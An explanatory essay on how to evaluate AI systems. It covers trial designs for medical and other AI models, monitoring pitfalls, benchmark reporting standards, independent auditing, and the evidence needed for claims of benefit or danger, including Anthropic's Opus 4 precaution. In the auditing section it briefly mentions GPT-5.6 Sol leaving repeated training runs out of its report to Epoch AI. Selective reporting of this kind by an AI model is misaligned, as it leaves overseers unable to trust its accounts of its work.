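*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called BRIDGE, which reuses data from an older model's trial and adds new patients where that data falls short. In its main version, researchers enrol only patients whom the model flags and randomly assign them to extra care or usual care. Suppose the new model flags 300 patients, 200 of whom the old model also flagged. If a standard trial needs 3,000 flagged patients and the old trial was that large, researchers can reuse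 the data of 2,000 and recruit 1,000 whom only the new model flags. With an 80% overlap, they would need to recruit only 600.

For BRIDGE, the overlap has to be among flagged patients, not all patients. Two models that each flag a different 10% of patients agree on the other 80%, but they flag none of the same patients, so researchers would have no data to reuse.

Nercessian and colleagues measured how much pairs of real models overlapped in the 5% of cases that each rated as highest risk. The overlap ranged from 2.5%, for two breast-imaging models trained to predict different things, to 64.8%, for two sepsis models. In a simulated trial of extra MRI scans for women at high risk of breast cancer, an overlap of 46.6% cut enrolment from 20,392 to 10,889 and saved about $2.9 million.

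These savings depend on the old and new trials having similar patients, care and outcome definitions, and on staff following both models' flags equally. For example, if more high-risk women now take a drug that prevents breast cancer, the old trial will overstate how many would develop the disease. The new model must also give the same outputs on archived records as it would have given live, and the infection model in Michigan showed that a model may not do this.

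A good overall result could also come entirely from the reused patients. If extra care prevents five bad outcomes per 100 among the 2,000 reused patients and none among the 1,000 new ones, the average is still 3.3 per 100. Researchers should therefore report results for the new patients separately, although these will be imprecise because the group is deliberately small.

Neither method transfers easily to chatbots, because they rarely write the same reply twice and a different reply changes what the user asks next. Researchers could group replies by the level of care they recommend, but two replies with the same recommendation may not be equally convincing.

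### Adding models to a running trial

A platform trial studies a disease instead of a single treatment. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) explains that researchers work under one master protocol and can test new treatments as they become available. Fosset and colleagues suggest doing the same with AI, adding each new version of a model as another group and retiring old versions.

Models tested at the same time can share a control group. Three separate trials with 300 people per group need 1,800 people, but a platform trial comparing all three models with one control group needs only 1,200. If the models arrive one after another, the saving mostly disappears, because each model needs control participants from its own period. Comparing this year's AI users with last year's control group would mix the model's effect with the effects of everything else that had changed. Testing many versions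 also produces more false positives, just as testing many outcomes does.

Righetti mentions a "continuous" trial that keeps recruiting participants as companies release new models. This would avoid setting up a new trial each time. But detecting a doubling of novices' success rate takes about 300 people per group, so with a new model every three months, the organisers would need about 600 novices a quarter, roughly four times as many as in the original trial.

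Researchers could need fewer trials if they tested access to the best current models instead of testing each model separately. Active Site did this to some extent when it added GPT-5 and Opus 4.1. Researchers could then pool results across several releases, but the average might hide a large benefit from the newest model.

### When a useful alert looks wrong

Monitoring a model's accuracy instead of repeating trials can mislead hospitals when doctors act on the model's alerts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without help. A model flags 160 patients, including 80 of those 100, so its sensitivity is 80% and its positive predictive value is 50%. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 40 of the 80 cases. The records now show 60 patients who deteriorated, 40 of them flagged. The model's sensitivity seems to have fallen to 67% and its positive predictive value to 25%, although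 its predictions haven't changed. If doctors had prevented all 80 cases, both figures would be zero.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, found large errors of this kind in simulations. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the model's apparent sensitivity was about 40% too low and its apparent positive predictive value about 65% too low. (Alerts can also make a model look better than it is, as may have happened with the second Epic sepsis model.)

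A hospital that takes the lower figures at face value might drop a useful model or retrain it on the new records. Retraining could teach the model that patients its alerts saved were never at risk. Michigan Medicine's *Findings underscore the need to track individuals affected by machine learning predictions* describes a Mount Sinai study in which retraining could make a model worse for this reason.

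One solution is to hide the model's output for a random sample of patients and measure its accuracy on them. Ansari and colleagues object that this may put patients at risk once the model has become part of normal care. They propose estimating how many cases the extra treatment prevented and adding them back. In the example, adding the 40 prevented cases to the 40 observed among flagged patients restores the positive predictive value to 50%. The correction depends on the estimate of what treatment prevents, which will be wrong if doctors treat the sickest patients first and the records don't show how sick they were.

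Fosset and colleagues suggest rules for when monitoring should lead to a new trial. Small shifts in calibration with no sign of harm need only further monitoring. If accuracy falls in a vulnerable group, researchers might test a corrected model by switching it on at different hospitals at randomly chosen times. If the definition of the disease changes, the hospital should pause the model until a full trial is complete. But a model that helps prevent the cases it predicts could look less accurate and trigger a trial, unless hospitals correct for prevented cases first.

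### Short trials with a control group

During an evaluation, developers may update the model, and users and their surroundings also change, partly in response to it. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these effects, but a randomised control group can because it experiences the same outside changes. A short trial also leaves less time for the model to change.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week trial of Medly, an AI tutor, in English secondary schools. Pupils were randomly assigned to revise a science topic with Medly or in their own way for about 30 minutes a week. The Medly group averaged 13.95 out of 35 on the final test and the control group 11.39, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.48). But 31% of the 929 pupils didn't take the final test, and the share was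 larger in the control group, so the comparison may be biased. The trial also measured learning over only a few weeks and didn't measure results in the pupils' final exams.

Harrison and colleagues present this as a first result, to be repeated with other pupils and later versions. Repeating the trial would show whether the benefit persists after updates, but it wouldn't correct a bias that every trial shared, such as losing more pupils from the control group.

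Developers could build similar trials into their updates by giving the new version to a random half of schools or clinics and leaving the others on the old one for a month. Nobody would have to work without AI, a requirement that has made some programmers refuse to take part in METR's trials. However, these trials would show only whether the new version is better than the old one, and a month is too short to measure effects on rare outcomes such as deaths.

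*AI as an intervention* warns that even adaptive trials may not keep up with improvements in AI, and suggests "safe micro-randomization" as another option. Micro-randomisation generally means making individual decisions at random, such as whether to show a particular alert, instead of assigning each person to one group for the whole trial. It works best when each decision has a quick effect that doesn't carry over to the next.

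### Trials twice a year

Righetti accepts that trials can't cover every release and proposes that developers keep running benchmarks on each new model. About twice a year, researchers would also run a large trial with several models to check what the benchmark scores mean for real users.

A trial could most easily validate a benchmark as a way to rule out large effects. Righetti gives a 15-percentage-point increase in novices' success rate as an example of an effect that would matter. If a trial shows that current models raise the rate by less than that, a similar later model that scores no higher on the benchmark probably would too. A trial the size of Active Site's would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point increase, so it could miss one.

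To predict the size of the effect from a benchmark, researchers would have to validate the benchmark as a surrogate, ideally by using it to predict the next trial's result before running the trial. If each trial tested one model, two years of trials would give only four data points, and the correlation between benchmark scores and trial effects would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. Testing several models in separate groups would give more data points but require more participants. Active Site's trial can't supply a separate data point for each model because participants could switch between models.

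Any such validation would expire when a new model scored above the range the trials covered, or when most models reached the top of the benchmark. It could also expire without a new release. Righetti notes that outside developers may take months to build tools that make a model more useful, and users may improve with practice.

The proposal works only if companies can meaningfully reverse their release decisions. If a trial finds that a model is more dangerous than expected, its developer can tighten the safeguards on a closed model, but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Righetti also excludes cases where the possible harm between trials is intolerable or the wait for the next trial is too long.

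That wait could exceed six months. If a company releases a model just after a trial begins, the next trial may start six months later, run for two months and take another six to report if it is as slow as Active Site's. The model would then have been in use for 14 months. Righetti expects future trials to take less time, but advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because building them can take months.

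## What evidence should capability and safety claims have to meet?

The standard of evidence should depend on what people will do with the claim. A company that says its model helps people should have to show it in a controlled trial, but an unproven danger can still justify a precaution that is easy to take. Current rules don't draw this distinction. Most require developers to test their models and disclose something about the results, but let them choose the tests.

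### What developers have to do now

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them under standardised protocols, as Dave, Truong and colleagues note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). Companies can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which asks for state-of-the-art evaluations and monitoring after release. The Code includes question sets, red-teaming and human uplift studies among its examples of suitable evaluation methods, so a company can follow it without running an uplift study.

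In the US, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (due to take effect in January 2027) focus on disclosure and do not specify how good the underlying safety tests must be. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes both as requiring public reporting of safety evaluations. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its safety framework, summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks when it releases a new frontier model, and report serious incidents.

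Developers' safety frameworks link test results to decisions. A company names a dangerous level of capability and promises stronger safeguards if a model reaches it. But the same company picks the level, chooses the test and interprets the result. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists controlled trials alongside benchmarks and red-teaming but doesn't specify when a company should run a controlled trial.

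None of these rules demands prospective evidence in the strict sense, where a company fixes a test plan in advance and then applies it to new cases. Monitoring and incident reports come from real use, but they have no comparison group. The EU's requirement could become stricter without a new law, because the AI Act refers to protocols that reflect the state of the art. If controlled trials became normal practice, regulators could argue that companies need them. That possibility gives voluntary proposals more weight.

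### The 33 guidelines for trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts rules from medicine and other fields, including CONSORT-AI, to trials that measure how AI affects people's performance. A developer that followed all 33 guidelines would register its plan, name one primary outcome, and measure participants' skill with AI before assigning them to groups. During the trial, it would log who used AI, since people in the control group can easily open a chatbot in another window. It would give the control group the same interface with the AI switched off, so that nobody mistakes the benefit of a better layout for the benefit of AI. Afterwards, it would share its data and disclose who funded the trial.

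For new claims about AI's effects, the guidelines replace the usual significance threshold of 0.05 with 0.005. Suppose researchers test 100 tools, of which ten work, and each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With the usual threshold, they can expect eight true findings and 4.5 false ones, so 36% of their findings are false. With the stricter threshold, they can expect 0.45 false findings, or about 5% of their findings.

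Under the stricter significance threshold, a trial needs about 70% more participants to keep the same 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Without a better estimate, the guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which requires roughly 330 to 590 people in total across two groups. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers had a median of 110 participants. The threshold can be looser for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

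A stricter threshold for statistical significance would reduce the risk of mistaking chance for a real effect, but it would not correct a biased comparison. METR's finding that AI slowed down experienced programmers would not pass, because its confidence interval implies a p-value of about 0.03, which would count only as suggestive. The four-week trial of the AI tutor Medly would pass easily, even though 31% of pupils missed the final test, which could have biased the comparison.

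The guidelines therefore also tie the strength of a claim to how much outsiders can check. At the lowest of four levels, researchers say which good practices they followed. At the second, they share their data and materials. At the third, an independent party confirms that the record is complete and the code runs. At the highest, others repeat the analysis or the whole study. Repeating the study matters because replications in the social sciences typically find less than half the original effect.

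The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. Romero-Severson and colleagues, who prefer detailed description to statistical tests, argue that regulators don't currently use uplift studies for go/no-go decisions. But companies do use trials to decide on safeguards, and to do so they need to know how large the effect is and how uncertain the estimate is.

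### What researchers say goes wrong

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running one in mid-2025. They identified nine problems from the interviews. Most of these, such as finding suitable participants and deciding what the control group may use, also occur in other trials. The only one they consider specific to language models is that the treatment can change during the study when a developer updates the model or its safety filters.

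The obvious remedy is to keep fixed versions of a model available to researchers until their trials end. Only the developer can do this for a closed model, so requiring it would place no burden on trial teams and would make their results much easier to interpret. Other suggestions include shared task libraries and common conventions for control groups, which would let readers compare trials.

The interviews also show that the public record is incomplete. The researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies, for commercial or security reasons. Only one of the people interviewed worked for an AI company, although Paskov and colleagues contacted several. If companies run many trials that outsiders never see, the published ones may mislead in either direction.

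### Reporting the tests in full

Most safety claims rest on benchmarks, which the 33 guidelines don't cover. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers would have to report the exact model version, which safety filters were on, how many times they ran the test and how much the scores varied. If they compared the model with people, they would also have to say who those people were and how they took the test. This would help readers assess claims that a model beats experts. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) criticises such claims for relying on weak and poorly described human comparisons.

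Some items on the STREAM checklist go beyond describing a finished test. The developer should state which results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong, and whether it registered those conditions in advance. It should also predict how models will perform in the near future. Outsiders could later check these predictions, so they are the part of STREAM closest to prospective evidence. The developer should also report how much time staff had to interpret the results before release.

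Full disclosure could help someone build a weapon, so McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave out sensitive details if they show those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. STREAM's bigger limitation is that, like medicine's reporting guidelines, it assesses how well a test is reported rather than how good the test is.

Even so, good reporting would be a big change. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the source left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of pairings of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a score. Where several had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.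 These figures cover benchmarks of all kinds, so they don't show how well companies report their most important safety tests.

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), written partly for companies that have to comply with the AI Act, covers benchmarks and uplift studies. It suggests practices for each stage of a test, from design to documentation. According to McCaslin and colleagues, these include registering the analysis in advance and stating the prompting methods and computing budget. More recent official guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, is narrower, with best practices for automated tests but not for red-teaming or expert assessments.

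### Measuring whether people benefit

Even a thorough benchmark report doesn't show that an AI makes anyone better off. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) want developers to measure usefulness directly, as how much the AI changes a person's ability to reach a goal. They accept that benchmarks are good enough for tracking progress and for low-stakes uses. For more consequential uses, they propose that developers register a plan before deployment, naming the people affected, the outcomes, the comparison and the timetable.

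In one invented example, a company is deciding whether to give a coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports that the assistant passes 89% of coding tests and that engineers finish tickets 32% faster. A fuller evaluation finds that senior engineers benefit, but that juniors lose skills and security reviews get worse, two problems the average score would have hidden.

The evidence required differs between fields. Companies that sell AI to schools would report whether students can still do the work without AI weeks or months later. Makers of coding assistants would publish separate results for junior and senior developers. Sellers of legal AI would need independent, preregistered audits of how often their products invent citations.

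Mondal and Bhardwaj support their case with 28 examples from education, medicine, software and law, including the first Epic sepsis model. These failures show that benchmarks can mislead, but not how often. Their basic formula subtracts a person's ability before using the AI from their ability afterwards, so the result can include improvement that had other causes. They also allow for a comparison with unassisted people at the same point in time, which is safer.

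They give two answers to the objection about cost. The first is that simulated users could predict long-term effects in days, once researchers have calibrated them against real data. But in the trial by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients were a poor guide to which scenarios real people found difficult, so the calibration would have to correct for a lot. The second is that the harm from bad deployments costs far more than evaluation. That supports spending on evaluation only if it would have prevented the harm, which they don't show.

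### Checking developers' claims from outside

Someone has to check that a developer met the standard, whatever it is. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose independent auditors with access to confidential information, including training processes, internal records and interviews with staff. The auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can do damage inside it before the model is released. They could choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's.

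The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. The leading companies should soon reach the second, where auditors see more confidential material and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet technically feasible. An audit's conclusions would expire when the assumptions behind them stopped being true, for example after a major update.

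An auditor could find selective reporting that outsiders would miss, such as the repeated training runs that GPT-5.6 Sol left out of its report to Epoch AI. But even if an auditor confirms every result, a test can still be too small to reveal rare failures. Auditors who depend on a company for their income may also hesitate to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues want financial disclosure, standard contracts and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and AI companies, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

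### Should claims of danger meet the same standard?

Claims of danger and claims of benefit need equally good methods. If Active Site's trial had lacked a control group, the success of a few novices who used a model could have been mistaken for proof of danger. A contaminated benchmark can exaggerate a dangerous ability as easily as a useful one.

The significance threshold is different, because the two mistakes have different consequences. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real danger at the 0.05 level has only about a 50% chance at the 0.005 level. A stricter threshold meant to prevent false hopes would therefore miss about half of the real dangers instead of a fifth. The 33 guidelines partly reflect this, since under them researchers should report all harms in each group, not only the statistically significant ones.

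A safety claim needs more evidence than a failure to find danger. To show that a model does not raise novices' success rate by a worrying amount, a trial has to rule out an increase of that size. MASAI did something similar when it showed that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. Active Site's trial found no significant effect but could not rule out a doubling, so it does not support calling these models either dangerous or safe.

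Between those two claims is a third, that a model might be dangerous, and most arguments about regulation are really about what it justifies.

### The case for strong evidence, and the reply

A restriction has drawbacks from the day it starts, while the harm it is meant to prevent may never happen. People can imagine a catastrophe for almost any technology, so if that were enough to justify restrictions, regulators could block many useful technologies. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a version of this argument in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, saying that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence.

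The investor Martin Casado argues that governments should first establish the marginal risk, meaning how much AI adds to what people can already do with existing computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk from very advanced AI are meaningless because no past data exist to calibrate them. Bommasani and 16 other AI researchers ask for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy.

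In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) discuss all of these views and reply that waiting for proof can mean waiting until harm occurs. Companies hold much of the evidence and can choose what to publish. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and an unprecedented harm leaves no data until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the 1986 disaster. People found that record reassuring, although nine successful flights are consistent with a failure rate of up to 28% per flight.

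Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research in order to delay regulation. That history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't show that calling for more research is wrong for AI. The argument about missing evidence is stronger because it holds even if everyone is honest. Hiscott (2025) adds in *Smokescreen* that a risk indicated by our best theories should be enough to justify a thorough investigation.

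The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register models, assess risks, report incidents or protect whistleblowers. Weak evidence is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce more evidence. By February 2025, the US had fully adopted only one of 15 such measures, a government AI institute, while the EU had adopted nine. SB 53 has since added several in California.

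On this reading, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani and colleagues want strong evidence for rules that are hard to reverse, while Casper and colleagues mostly defend rules that are easier to reverse. The line isn't always clear, though. Registering a model takes some paperwork, but requiring a trial as expensive as Active Site's would also be a process rule, and it could seriously burden a small developer.

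### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

Neither side's position settles what to do when a danger is severe, the evidence is weak and a decision can't wait. Anthropic faced this situation when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could not rule it out as it had for earlier models. It added the safeguards anyway, mainly filters against dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model.

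The evidence would not have met the standard for a claim of benefit. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports uplift ratios of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Sonnet 4 from Anthropic's controlled trial, and classifies the analysis as purely descriptive. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 without the extra safeguards. The paper also lists a 2025 Anthropic laboratory study that found no evidence of uplift, but its eight participants were far too few to exclude a large effect.

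Active Site's later trial, which tested models of about the same generation, doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake. The trial didn't rule out a large effect, and Anthropic had to decide before the trial began. Whether the decision was sensible depends on how likely the danger seemed at the time and how bad it would have been to take an unnecessary precaution or omit a necessary one.

### When precaution pays

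Suppose that missing a real danger costs 1,000 units and adding a needless safeguard costs 10. If p is the probability that the danger is real, going without the safeguard has an expected cost of 1,000p. Adding it has an expected cost of 10(1 − p), assuming that it works perfectly and counts as a cost only when nobody needed it. Precaution is cheaper when

1,000p > 10(1 − p)

which is true if p is above 10/1,010, or about 1%. A decision-maker who thinks that a model is 97% likely to be harmless should still add the safeguard.

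The threshold changes a lot with the costs.

| Cost of a missed danger | Cost of a needless safeguard | Precaution pays if the probability of danger is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

If the safeguard prevents only half of the damage, the threshold in the original example rises from 1% to about 2%.

The same calculation shows how good a safety test has to be before a company can drop the safeguard. Suppose a model has a 5% probability of being dangerous before the test, and the test gives a false alarm for 5% of harmless models. If the test detects only half of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the probability to 2.7%, and the company should keep the safeguard. If it detects 90% of them, a clean result lowers the probability to about 0.6%, and the company can drop the safeguard. A company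 that wants fewer restrictions therefore has a reason to pay for a better test.

No one has observed the catastrophe in question, so nobody knows how much damage it would do. Estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten, which is enough to move the threshold from 1% to 0.1% or to 9%. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest when the threshold is low, because anyone can make the threshold tiny by imagining a big enough disaster, and people can't reliably tell a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.01%.

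The harm done by a needless safeguard is also hard to measure. Filters on biology questions may turn away researchers who work on vaccines, and a delayed release may postpone benefits that nobody will count. However, a company can loosen a filter when better evidence arrives, but it can't recall model weights that people have downloaded. This makes a temporary safeguard less harmful than a permanent ban, and it can justify more caution about publishing weights than about offering the same model through a website.

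The losses also fall on different people. If a company would bear only a tenth of the damage from a missed danger, its threshold is 9% when society's is 1%, so it will sometimes skip a safeguard that everyone else would want. A regulator may have the opposite bias, since people are more likely to blame it for a disaster than for a useful product that never appeared. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (2026) finds that regulators have little guidance on when requiring an evaluation is proportionate. Their rules could therefore protect too little or cost too much.

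### The weakest evidence for each kind of claim

The table draws on these proposals and on the relevant trials and tests. No single proposal contains it, and a high-stakes decision may need more than the minimum evidence shown.

| Claim | Weakest evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The model can do X | One verified success that it could not have copied |
| Model A is better than model B at a task | The same uncontaminated test for both, with versions, settings and margins of error |
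| The model does X as well as experts | Experts and the model doing the same tasks, with a clear account of who the experts were |
| The model is accurate at a particular hospital | A silent trial on live cases there |
| The model helps people do X | A randomised comparison with people who lack it, at p < 0.005 if the claim is new |
| The model improves health or learning | A randomised trial that measures that outcome, and for learning, a later test without AI |
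| The model may be dangerous enough for a cheap, reversible safeguard | A plausible route to harm, and tests that can't rule it out |
| The model makes people more able to cause harm | A controlled trial whose confidence interval excludes no effect |
| The model does not add a worrying amount of risk | A trial, or a benchmark validated by trials, whose upper limit is below that amount |
| The model does Z less than once in N uses | About 3N independent, realistic tests without a failure, then monitoring after release |
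| The company follows its own safety policy | An independent audit with access to confidential records |
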